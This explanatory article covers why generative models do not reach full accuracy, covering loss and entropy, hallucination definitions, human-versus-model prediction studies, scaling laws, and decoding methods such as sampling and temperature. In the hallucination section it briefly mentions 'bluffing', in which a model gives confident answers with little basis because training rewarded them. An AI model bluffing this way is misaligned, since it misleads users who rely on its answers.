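# Why generative models aim below 100 percent accuracy, and how plausible output and hallucination are linked

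## What does it mean for a generative model to aim below 100 percent accuracy?

A generative model is a computer program that learns a probability distribution over text, images or other data and produces new samples from it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and image generators such as Stable Diffusion run on generative models. The examples a model learns from come from what researchers call the training distribution, which is roughly all the text or pictures that might have appeared in the training set, some far more likely than others. Nobody can write down that distribution, and developers have only a finite dataset. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes how they adjust the model to minimise a measure of how far its own distribution is from the one behind the data. The model then generates output by drawing samples from its own distribution. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large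 Language Models* (2026) gives the same two-part goal of approximating an unknown distribution and then drawing new samples from it.

Unlike a generative model, a database returns either a stored record or nothing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical question-and-answer database joined to a calculator. It returns the chemical symbol for gold, works out 3 + 8, and outputs "I don't know" for everything outside its fixed range. If its entries are right, it never states a falsehood, but it also cannot write a letter of condolence or a limerick. A generative model can, because it has no fixed list of answers and assigns some probability to sentences nobody has written before.

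A requirement of 100 percent accuracy is clear for a database, because its output can be compared with a stored original, but for a generative model we first have to ask what the output should match.

### How developers build one

A language model is a generative model for text. It works in tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. A model may process the name DEEPSEEK as D, EEP, SEE and K. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers give the model an enormous body of text and adjust it to assign more probability to the token that came next. Nobody labels the sentences true or false. The model gets only positive examples of fluent language, as OpenAI's post *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), which accompanied the paper of the same name, notes.

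Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the scoring with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model is given "I really like", and its penalty is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to "chocolate", the word that followed. A probability of 10 percent gives a penalty of 2.3, 50 percent gives 0.69, and only 100 percent gives zero. The average penalty across all tokens is the cross-entropy loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better.

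A model that had simply memorized its training text would score misleadingly well on that text, so developers measure the loss on held-out data, which they keep out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) discusses a recent case in which OpenAI scored 13 of its models on a fixed held-out set from the company's own code.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text in ways that resemble its training data. Given a question, it may answer, or it may add more questions, since many documents contain lists of questions. Post-training uses further examples or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant. Kaplan (2026), chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that reinforcement learning at this stage teaches a model to solve science problems, write code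 and be helpful, honest and harmless. According to Raschka, post-training lets the model access the knowledge it gained in pretraining.

Many image generators are diffusion models, which learn to undo the random noise that developers add step by step to training pictures (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*). To make a new picture, such a model starts from pure noise and gradually removes it until a realistic image appears (*Generative Models*, 2026).

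### Three kinds of accuracy

*Reproduction accuracy* is how closely a model's output copies its training examples. If the training set contains an obituary, for example, we can give the model the opening line and compare its output with the rest of the obituary, word for word. A complete match is perfect reproduction.

*Prediction accuracy* is how often the model's top guess is the next token that a human actually wrote in unseen text. If somebody writes "I really like chocolate" and the model's likeliest word after "like" was "coffee", that is a miss. It is a miss even if "chocolate" came a close second. (The loss is more forgiving here, because it credits the model for whatever probability "chocolate" did get.)

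*Factual accuracy* is the share of a model's statements that are true. Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Each chatbot produced a title and a year, and none got either right. One answer was "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games", a plausible title for a dissertation in his field.

A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If it copies a training document that contains a mistake, it reproduces the text perfectly but gets the fact wrong. Daphne Ippolito of Carnegie Mellon University makes a similar point in *Shining a Light on AI Hallucinations*, published in Communications of the ACM: a model may faithfully represent what it acquired in training even though the information is wrong. A good paraphrase of an encyclopedia article can be true throughout without matching any sentence of the original,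 and a sentence about liking coffee isn't false just because it differs from the training text.

### No one picks the number

"Aiming below 100 percent" is a loose phrase. In pretraining, developers try to get the loss as low as they can. They do not normally choose an accuracy such as 95 percent and train until the model reaches it. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) describes modern AI as mostly harnessing what comes out of training a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, argues for measuring progress by the loss.

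overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists figures from his post: a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If the average runs over tokens in the way Raschka describes, a loss of 0.76 means that the model gave the true next token a probability of about 47 percent (as a geometric mean). That is not a hit rate, since a token with a 47 percent chance will often be the top guess. But it does show how far from certainty a very capable model can be. Nor has the loss settled at some level that OpenAI regards as good enough. Cotra and Denain calculate that since early 2026 it has fallen about seven times faster than it did from 2022 through 2025.

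Developers do talk about stopping at a number in one setting, when they discuss how to limit dangerous capabilities. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough. Kaplan welcomes shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Whichever measure they used, the limit would not reflect a view that a slightly inaccurate model is the better product.

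Models fall short of 100 percent for different reasons, depending on the kind of accuracy. When accuracy means reproducing the training data, developers want the model to fall short. Kalai and colleagues consider a base model that only regurgitates random documents from an error-free corpus. It makes no errors but fails at the basic task of language modelling, which is to match the distribution that the documents came from. Real models do copy some of their training data, and this is useful when a user asks for the text of a Shakespeare sonnet, but most requests can't be answered with an existing document.

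No one can predict text perfectly, because the words so far do not determine which word a person will write next. More training may teach a model how often "chocolate" follows "really like," but it will not teach the model what a particular writer was about to say.

False statements only make a model's answers worse. Someone who asks for a date wants the right date, and fiction is hardly an exception, since the user has asked for invention. OpenAI measures accuracy as the share of questions a model gets right, so an honest "I don't know" lowers the score just as a wrong answer does. OpenAI argues that accuracy will never reach 100 percent, because some real-world questions are unanswerable whatever the model's size or search tools. A model can therefore score below 100 percent without stating falsehoods.

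The company's own example compares two models on SimpleQA, a test of factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 24 percent correctly and 75 percent wrongly, and abstained on 1 percent. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22 percent correctly and 26 percent wrongly, and abstained on 52 percent. The older model scores two points higher on the share of all questions answered correctly. But the newer one scores higher on factual accuracy, which here means the share of statements that are true, by about 46 percent to 24. The newer model makes far fewer false statements, but more than half of the answers it gives are still wrong, so abstention has not made it reliable.

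### What counts as a hallucination

A hallucination is a plausible output that is false or, in images, one that could not occur in the real data. This is close to the usage of Kalai and colleagues, who study "plausible falsehoods", but researchers have never agreed on one meaning. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word to machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers on summarisation then applied it to any claim that the source document did not support, even a true one. It later came to cover falsehoods about the world in general. If a model is given a passage that places Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives, it might answer that he is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might still call that a hallucination, even though a researcher who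 tests general knowledge might call it correct.

A reported "hallucination rate" can mean quite different things in different papers. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) audited the text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35 percent define it as a confident or plausible error. Of 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so. Kim, Gal and colleagues propose using the word only for confident errors, because a reader who sees "I am not sure, but maybe" at least knows to check the answer.

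Two other kinds of failure are easy to confuse with a plausible falsehood like the invented dissertation title. One is the visible glitch. Aithal and colleagues trained a diffusion model on small black-and-white images with three columns. The first column could hold a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with a probability of one half, so no training image contained the same shape twice. A small fraction of the model's images did. The team also trained a model on photographs of hands, and it generated hands with extra or missing fingers. They call these images hallucinations because the real data would produce them with essentially zero probability. A viewer who looks closely can see a sixth finger, but a reader can't tell that a date is false just by looking at it. The nearest equivalent in text is nonsense, which Kalai and colleagues set aside because the best language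 models rarely produce it.

The other kind of error is the ordinary reasoning mistake, in which the model has the facts it needs but uses them wrongly. Liu and colleagues illustrate how this differs from hallucination with software that operates a web page. If the software reports clicking a "Submit" button on a page that has none, it has hallucinated the button, but if it represents the page correctly and picks the wrong button, it has made a planning error. They also want to exclude bluffing, in which the model gives confident answers with little basis because training has rewarded them. However, their formal definition doesn't exclude it, because any output with at least one false claim counts as a hallucination, whatever the cause.

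Some errors are borderline cases of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered 2 or 3 each time. This looks like a reasoning error, since the answer is in the question and a related model that spells the word out letter by letter counts reliably. Kalai and colleagues still class the miscount as a hallucination, of the type that contradicts the user's prompt. It fits the definition above because "2" is both plausible and false, but correcting it takes better reasoning rather than more facts about the world.

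### Whether falsehood comes with the design

Popular accounts often fail to distinguish the three kinds of accuracy. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will always make things up* argues that the systems will always invent because they learn to predict the next likely word, not to tell the truth. But next-word prediction cannot be the whole explanation for invented birthdays, since the same objective produces nearly flawless spelling, as OpenAI observes. The headline of heise's *OpenAI Paper* calls hallucinations apparently unavoidable, and the article quotes the sentence about accuracy never reaching 100 percent. Yet OpenAI's post lists "Hallucinations are inevitable" as a misconception, because a model can abstain.

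The article in Communications of the ACM is more careful, but it quotes Anima Anandkumar of the California Institute of Technology calling hallucinations "a feature rather than a bug", because developers reward plausible text over factual text. It also reports Ippolito's argument that the qualities behind hallucinations can help people make new art, music and product designs. The value there lies in novelty, which requires only that the model not copy, since a melody can be new without anything being false. Anandkumar also describes a toolkit that checks every step of a mathematical proof and, she says, leads to "100% accuracy", so at least in that domain she does not regard error as part of the design.

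Still, the popular view may be right for reasons its proponents do not give. The database with a calculator avoids every falsehood, but it lacks nearly everything people want from a generative model. Kalai and colleagues themselves argue that a well-trained base model will make some errors for statistical reasons, even if its training text contains none. It remains unclear whether a model that composes new text, and cannot predict with certainty what a person would have written next, must therefore state some falsehoods.

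## Why can human text not be predicted perfectly?

Even a predictor that knew exactly how often people follow "I really like" with "chocolate" would still have to guess what a particular writer will put next. Entropy measures this remaining uncertainty and sets the lowest loss that any language model can reach. The measure comes from information theory, the mathematics of messages that Claude Shannon founded in 1948.

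### A choice between three continuations

Suppose that after a certain context 70 percent of people write A, 20 percent write B and 10 percent write C. The surprisal of a continuation is the negative logarithm of its probability, which comes to 0.36 for A, 1.61 for B and 2.30 for C. Entropy is the average surprisal, weighted by how often each continuation occurs:

H(p) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) = 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 2.30 ≈ 0.80

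Here p(x) is the share of people who write x. Natural logarithms give the entropy in nats, and base-2 logarithms give it in bits. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so 0.80 nats is 1.16 bits. The entropy would be zero if everyone wrote A, and 1.10 nats, the maximum for three options, if A, B and C were equally common.

If people continue a text with A 70 percent of the time, B 20 percent and C 10 percent, a model that always guesses A will be right 70 percent of the time. No other strategy does better, but this model never produces B or C. A model that samples from the true probabilities matches a fresh human choice only 54 percent of the time (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01), which is also how often two people writing independently would agree. Over a thousand continuations, it produces roughly 700 As, 200 Bs and 100 Cs, as people do.

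### What the loss is made of

A real model does not know p. It has its own probabilities, q, and its average loss on this choice is the cross-entropy, where the surprisals come from the model but the weights still come from people:

H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x)

Adding and subtracting H(p) splits the loss into two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

The second part, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the human ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only if q equals p for every continuation. Training can shrink the divergence, but it cannot do anything about the entropy, so the best possible loss in the example is 0.80 and not zero. Here is how five different models would score:

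| Model's probabilities for A, B and C (percent) | How often its top guess is right | Loss (nats) | Excess over the entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 20, 10 | 70% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 50, 30, 20 | 70% | 0.89 | 0.09 |
| 35, 36, 29 | 20% | 1.06 | 0.26 |
| 98, 1, 1 | 70% | 1.40 | 0.59 |
| 100, 0, 0 | 70% | infinite | infinite |

Four of the five models have the same prediction accuracy, but their losses range from the best possible to the worst possible. The model that gives A a probability of 98 percent has a higher loss than one that gives each letter a probability of one third, which has a loss of 1.10. Its loss is even higher than that of the model that wrongly ranks B first, although that model's top guess is right far less often.

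The last model's loss is infinite because it gives B zero probability, someone eventually writes B, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite. In practice, language models give every token some probability, so overconfidence normally leads to a large but finite penalty. Ivanov gives an extreme case in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*: a model that never outputs the letter Z has an infinite loss on ordinary text, no matter how capable it is.

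In running text, the same sum applies at every token, and the entropy floor is the average over all contexts. Entropy is low after "the United States of", where nearly everyone writes "America", and high at the start of a new paragraph, where many words are plausible.

The example assumed the true frequencies, but nobody can look them up. A real context of several hundred words has usually occurred once in history, with one continuation, so nobody can count how many people would have continued it with B. Researchers can measure a model's loss on held-out text, but this loss is the sum of entropy and divergence, and the measurement doesn't separate the two. Apart from sampling error, every measured loss is therefore an upper bound on the entropy floor, and finding the floor itself takes further argument.

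### From guessing letters to scaling laws

Shannon made the first serious attempt to measure how predictable English text is in a 1951 paper, *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*. He had people guess a passage one character at a time, choosing from 26 letters and a space, and keep guessing each character until they got it right. In one example of 102 characters, the subject was right on the first guess 79 times and needed more than five guesses only 8 times. Mistakes came mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in more ways.

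To turn guess counts into entropy, Shannon imagined that the subject had an identical twin who would make the same guesses in the same order. The twin could then recover the passage from just the number of guesses each character took. Most of those numbers are ones, so the list carries much less information than the 4.75 bits per character needed for 27 equally likely symbols. Given the 100 preceding characters, Shannon estimated the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. In 1978 Thomas Cover and Roger King had people bet on the next character instead, because bet sizes indicate probabilities as well as rankings, and got an estimate of about 1.3 bits. Both methods use people, who predict imperfectly, in place of an ideal predictor.

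Computers now do the predicting that the twin did. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that if sender and receiver share a predictive model, encoding a token takes about as many bits as its surprisal, and arithmetic coding can encode even a long text to within a couple of bits of its total surprisal. A better predictor is therefore a better compressor, which is why Pachocki can describe pretraining as training a compressor.

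*tufazip* (He, 2026) describes a recent program of this kind, which compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia into 105,388,353 bytes, or 0.84 bits per byte. The total includes the decoder and the model's initial weights, so any text stored in the decompression program would count toward it. The model keeps learning as it works through the file, and the decoder repeats the same learning steps, much like Shannon's twin. The file contains formatting markup, which is more regular than prose, so the 0.84 figure is not directly comparable to the 1.3 bits for English. It is also not the lower limit for this file, because the program came second on its benchmark and at least one other had already compressed the same text further.

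Another approach is to train many models and work out where their losses are heading. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, better known by the name of the model it introduced, Chinchilla. They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a formula to the losses:

L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

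N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero, leaving a loss of 1.69 nats per token, which Hoffmann and colleagues interpret as the entropy of natural text. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, the last two terms are about 0.08 and 0.16, so by this formula roughly seven eighths of the model's loss was irreducible. A loss of 1.69 means an average probability of about 18 percent for the token that actually came next.

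The constant's second decimal should not be relied on. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula in 2024, using data they reconstructed from one of the original charts, and got a constant of 1.82. The constant is an extrapolation to a model of infinite size with infinite data, which nobody can train. Its value is also specific to one mixture of text and one way of splitting it into tokens, and it may include error from patterns that this family of models would never learn at any size.

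### People against models

If human text were predictable and machines were just bad at predicting it, people should predict it much better than machines do. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, using passages from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages.

The first experiment measured how accurately people predict the next token. Sixty people, either staff and advisers of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research or members of a Facebook group, were paid $30 an hour to work through random passages on a website. They guessed each token and saw the right answer before guessing the next. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29 percent of the time on average. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of 2020, scored 56 percent on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller, scored higher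 than every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people guessed more than 500 tokens each, which took them about five hours, and scored between 26 and 32 percent.

Some of this gap comes from the tokens themselves, because people do not naturally think in word fragments. When the researchers kept only tokens that were whole words, the gap narrowed considerably. They were unsure how to interpret this, since the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. An independent comparison by Ariel Goldstein and colleagues, also from 2022, also found that a model predicted better than people, though by a smaller margin. The pooled guesses of 50 people on a podcast transcript were 28 percent accurate, against 36 percent for GPT-2.

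A top guess doesn't show the rest of the distribution, so the second experiment tried to measure human perplexity. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so a loss of 0.80 nats gives a perplexity of about 2.2, equivalent to choosing among about 2.2 equally likely options. A person can't give a probability for each of some 50,000 possible tokens, as a model does, so Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 participants a passage and two candidate tokens, the real one and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. They asked how likely the first candidate was to be the real one, and participants chose from 11 values between 1 and 99 percent.

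Each answer yields a ratio between two probabilities, and enough ratios determine the true token's probability, because all the probabilities must add up to 1. Suppose the true token has only two rivals and a person considers each a quarter as likely. The true token's probability is then 1 / (1 + 0.25 + 0.25), or 67 percent. With 50,000 rivals, the team could ask about only a small sample, so it weighted the answers to account for the rest. It also scored the game so that players did best by reporting the ratio they believed. By this estimate, human perplexity was worse than that of the small GPT-2 model.

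This second result is much less reliable than the first. It rests on 120 passages and assumes that everyone has the same probabilities in mind. Some participants found the scoring hard to understand. Anyone who is poor at putting numbers on their confidence will get a high perplexity, however well they predict words, and the researchers acknowledge that this probably accounts for part of the result. Still, the result has a better basis than the human perplexity of 12 that people used to quote against GPT-3's 20.5, which came from fitting a curve to human ratings of machine-written sentences and extending it far beyond the data.

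Readers who commented on an early version of the study disputed whether the contest was fair. One pointed out that when we call a program superhuman at Go, we mean it beats people who have trained for years and were the best of a large population to begin with. Nobody has trained seriously at guessing tokens. Someone who replied guessed that even the best humans would lose to GPT-3, but was unsure about GPT-2.

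Another reader objected to calling the models superhuman at "language modelling" at all, since people build them to write. If you train a robot to play tennis by having it imitate players, the reader argued, it reaches human level when it plays as well as they do, and not when it can predict their next muscle movement. The team answered that it had wanted to compare people and models on the task the models train for, and that writing well is a different task. I think both sides have a point, one might say, but only the team's bears on entropy: a writer needs one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them. (Whether predicting people is harder than being one is another matter.)

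One of the researchers later conceded, after more analysis for peer reviewers, that the original results were slightly overstated. People's trouble with tokens and fine-grained probabilities explained much of why they did worse than the models. He remained confident that, in practical use, people predict text worse than even the smallest base models.

The study does not show how much prediction error is unavoidable. A person's score, like a model's loss, reflects both the uncertainty in the text and the guesser's ignorance. GPT-3 was right almost twice as often as the participants on the same kind of text, which means much of what people failed to predict was predictable.

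### How well current models predict

Those models are all old now. In November 2026, Pachocki published losses for newer ones: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a later model.

It matters which unit these figures are in. Raschka explains the chart in terms of natural logarithms averaged over tokens, which makes them nats per token. An older figure fits with this. In its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI charted the model's loss on internal code at a little over 1 bit per word, and 0.91 nats is 1.31 bits. If the new figures were in bits, GPT-4 would now be below 1. (The two test sets may differ, so this is only a rough check.)

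Measured in nats, the losses of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 correspond to average probabilities of 37 and 40 percent for the true next token, compared with 47 percent for the later model. This average can be far below the share of tokens the model guesses correctly, because a few tokens given a very low probability can lower it sharply. In the study by Shlegeris and colleagues, GPT-J-6B had a perplexity of 12.5 on held-out passages from the Pile, a large text collection. That is an average probability of 8 percent, but the model's top guess was right 58 percent of the time.

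The loss of 0.76 is far below the 1.69 that Hoffmann and colleagues gave as the floor, but the two figures don't conflict, because the test set is OpenAI's own code and code repeats itself more than prose does. Once a programmer has named a variable, the same name will recur, and the language's grammar determines many of the brackets and keywords. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the programmer's choices, such as what to name a variable, what to write in a comment, and which function to put first.

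For the evaluation organisation METR, Cotra, Denain and Tom Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until a break in February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after it. This means the average probability a model gave to the right token used to grow by about 2 percent a year, in relative terms, and now grows by about 17 percent.

The shape of this curve is uncertain for several reasons. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) raises the possibility that OpenAI did not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce longer tokens. Each token then contains more text to predict, so the loss per token would rise even if the model predicted the text equally well. An uncorrected change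 would hide some of the earlier progress and make the later acceleration look sharper than it was.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape is an artefact of measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits to having little held-out data. Ord also objects that recent models train more heavily on code, so a test on code would make them look better than they are. Ivanov has some evidence against this objection. He measured the losses of the base models behind 19 reasoning models with openly available weights, adjusting for differences between tokenizers. He used web text, code and miscellaneous data that all appeared after the models' training data ended. Models that did well on one of these kinds of data generally did well on the others, but OpenAI's models were not among the 19.

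Even if the acceleration is real, its cause may be ordinary. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then used two years of accumulated research and spare computing power all at once. gw offers this as the default explanation, not as an established fact. It fits the long flat stretch before the acceleration. Don't Wory About the Vase observes that GPT-5.2 had barely a lower loss than GPT-4, which was almost three years older, and concludes that OpenAI's progress in between came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning.

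The dispute over the cause matters little for the entropy floor. The loss on OpenAI's code was still falling at the last published point, so the floor for that code must be lower than any loss measured so far. Kaplan has published a curve for Anthropic's models that also falls over time, but the two companies' numbers are hard to compare because their tokenizers and test data differ. At the current pace of 0.156 a year, the loss on OpenAI's code would fall from 0.76 to zero in just under five years. A model with zero loss would predict with certainty every name and comment that OpenAI's programmers were going to write. That is impossible, so the decline must slow before then, but the published losses don't show when.

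A model may become more useful even after it stops getting better at prediction. Ivanov compared models with the same base-model loss and found that newer ones scored higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The gain was 6.9 points a year, about half the overall rate of progress among the best open-weight reasoning models.

The lowest error a predictor can reach also depends on how much context it has. Shannon's estimates of the entropy of English fell as he gave his subjects more of the preceding text. Similarly, a model that could read a programmer's notes and earlier projects would predict the next line of code more accurately than one that saw only the current file. It would still have to guess wherever the notes left the programmer a choice.

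## Why do models sample instead of always giving the likeliest answer?

A language model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and other software turns those probabilities into text, a step called decoding. Developers usually have this software draw tokens at random, because always taking the likeliest token can work surprisingly badly for longer text. In the example of continuations A, B and C, with shares of 70, 20 and 10 percent, always choosing the likeliest one is still right more often than any other rule.

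### Turning probabilities into text

*Greedy decoding* adds the most likely token to the text, runs the model again on the longer text, and repeats until the most likely token is an end marker. This does not always produce the most likely text as a whole. Suppose a model starting an email gives "Thanks" a probability of 60 percent and "Good" 40 percent. Many words could follow "Thanks", and the most likely, "for", gets 40 percent. After "Good", the word "morning" gets 90 percent. Greedy decoding writes "Thanks for", which has a combined probability of 24 percent, even though "Good morning" has 36 percent.

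*Beam search* looks further ahead by keeping several partial texts at once. It extends each with the possible next tokens and retains the ones with the highest total probability. A beam of width two would keep both "Thanks" and "Good" and find "Good morning" one step later. The search can still miss the likeliest text, because there are far too many possible texts to check them all.

*Sampling* draws each token at random according to its probability, so four emails in ten would start with "Good". *Temperature* changes the probabilities before the draw. The model first computes a raw score u, called a logit, for each token, and a formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities, with the temperature T as a divisor:

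p(i) = exp(u(i) / T) / Σ exp(u(j) / T)

At T = 1 this gives the model's own probabilities. For any other temperature, raising those probabilities to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to 1 gives the same result. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, a temperature of 0.5 means squaring them, which gives 0.49, 0.04 and 0.01, or about 0.91, 0.07 and 0.02 after rescaling. A temperature of 2 means taking square roots, which gives about 0.52, 0.28 and 0.20 after rescaling. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches 1. Because 1/T is undefined at zero, software normally treats a temperature of zero as an instruction to decode greedily.

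*Top-k sampling* keeps only the k likeliest tokens, rescales their probabilities and draws from those. *Top-p sampling*, also called nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of top tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In the example, k = 2 and p = 0.8 both remove C and leave A with 78 percent and B with 22. The number of tokens top-p keeps depends on the context. It might keep a single token after "the United States of" and hundreds at the start of a paragraph, whereas top-k with k = 40 keeps 40 in both places.

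### The likeliest text is not typical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 percent of the time and someone flips it 100 times. Heads is more likely than tails on every flip, so the most likely sequence is 100 heads. It is about 11 million times as likely as any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails. But there are about 14 billion billion billion sequences with exactly 60 heads, and only one with 100. The chance of getting all heads is therefore only about 1 in 15 sextillion (a sextillion has 21 zeros), while about 97 percent of runs have between 50 and 70 heads.

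Even a model that had learned this coin's odds perfectly would output 100 heads under greedy decoding, and a reader would conclude that the coin always lands heads. Human text is similar because writers regularly use words that aren't the likeliest choice, and a long passage without any such words would be unusual.

Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, measured how odd the likeliest text is. They gave the openings of held-out web pages to GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model with 762 million parameters, and generated 5,000 continuations of up to 200 tokens with each decoding method. They counted a continuation as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row. They also used the same model to compute the perplexity of each set of texts.

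| Source of the text | Ends in repetition | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% | 1.50 |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% | 1.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.48 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.78% | 6.88 |
| Temperature 0.9 | 0.66% | 10.25 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.13 |
| Sampling at temperature 1 | 0.22% | 22.73 |
| Human writers | 0.28% | 12.38 |

GPT-2 assigned far higher probability to the output of beam search, which looks for the most probable text, than to human-written text, yet more than a quarter of that output ended in a loop. When continuing a story about unicorns in the Andes, beam search repeated the name of a Mexican university over and over. With a beam of 64 or more, the same prompt produced no text at all, because each added token lowers the total probability and stopping immediately scored best. Loops also reinforce themselves, because GPT-2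 gave a phrase a higher probability each time it was repeated.

Plain sampling failed in the opposite way. Samples from a perfect model would be statistically indistinguishable from human text, so the gap between 22.73 and 12.38 reflects errors in GPT-2's probabilities. Holtzman and colleagues blame the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely but together get too much probability. If the model has a 2 percent chance of picking an unsuitable token at every step, a 200-token passage has a 98 percent chance of containing at least one, and the model then has to continue from it. One sampled passage about stranded whales included the word "umidauda", apparently a kind of bird.

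Top-p sampling, which the team invented, removes most of the tail of unlikely words. It scored highest (0.97) on a measure that combines human ratings with the model's probabilities, though top-k sampling with k = 640 was close at 0.94.

The team conjectured that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text will never be the most probable text, and that larger models trained in the same way were unlikely to solve the problem. The conjecture about larger models has held up only in part. According to *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* by Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), repetition became less severe as models grew and developers improved the data for post-training. It then returned in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer.

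### Loops in reasoning models

Pipis and colleagues tested open reasoning models on problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics contest. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at each of six temperatures from 0 to 1, and counted a response as looping if it contained the same 30-token string at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures. Under greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its responses, compared with only 4 percent for QwQ-32B, the larger model whose outputs it was trained on. A student that had learned its teacher's distribution perfectly would loop about as rarely as the teacher, so the team concludes that imperfect learning is a key cause of looping.

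They describe one way this can happen. Suppose that at a certain point in the training examples, the author takes the right next step 70 percent of the time and restates an earlier fact 30 percent of the time. The right step differs from problem to problem. If the model cannot tell which of five steps is right, the best it can do is split the 70 percent evenly, giving each 14 percent. Restating a fact is easy to learn, so it keeps its 30 percent. Greedy decoding therefore restates the fact, arrives at much the same choice, and restates it again. Sampling tries a new step 70 percent of the time. The team trained small models on an artificial path-finding task with these proportions, and the models did get stuck at low temperatures.

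Raising the temperature gets a model out of a loop but doesn't teach it which step is right, so the team calls it a stopgap. Even at high temperatures, the OpenThinker models wrote longer responses than their teacher model.

Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0, because lower settings may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex mathematics and reasoning. From Gemini 3.6 Flash on, Google ignores any temperature, top-k or top-p value that a programmer sends. Anthropic's *migration guide* states that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models return an error for any non-default value of these settings. Both companies advise programmers to steer the model with written instructions instead.

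### Why turning up the temperature adds little variety

Low temperatures make text repetitive and high ones make it more varied, but only within the limits of what the model has learned. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) proves that temperature cannot add an output the model gives zero probability or change how the model ranks its outputs. Suppose people choose A and B equally often and C rarely, but the model gives them probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. Raising the temperature brings A and B closer together, but it also brings C closer to both, so no temperature gives the human proportions.

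In real models, many good options rank below bad ones. Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling More, Getting Less*, report that GPT-5.5 kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile" when asked for a random city. To find where the other valid options ranked, they took possible next tokens from open models, including very unlikely ones, let the model complete the text greedily after each, and had another model judge whether the result made sense. A few valid tokens held most of the probability. The rest were scattered among invalid ones in the tail, so raising the temperature made both more likely. Top-k and top-p sampling do not solve this, because a strict cutoff removes valid tokens and a loose one lets in invalid ones. The losses also multiply with each token. Larger models did slightly better, but the trade-off remained.

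Measurements of finished text fit this account. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) compared models with people on three open-ended tasks. At a temperature of 1.0, the models' answers covered more of the range of human answers than at 0.3, but more of them also fell outside it. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) found that a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained for variety wrote more varied stories at a temperature of 0.8 than a comparison version did at 1.2. Training seems to affect variety more than temperature does.

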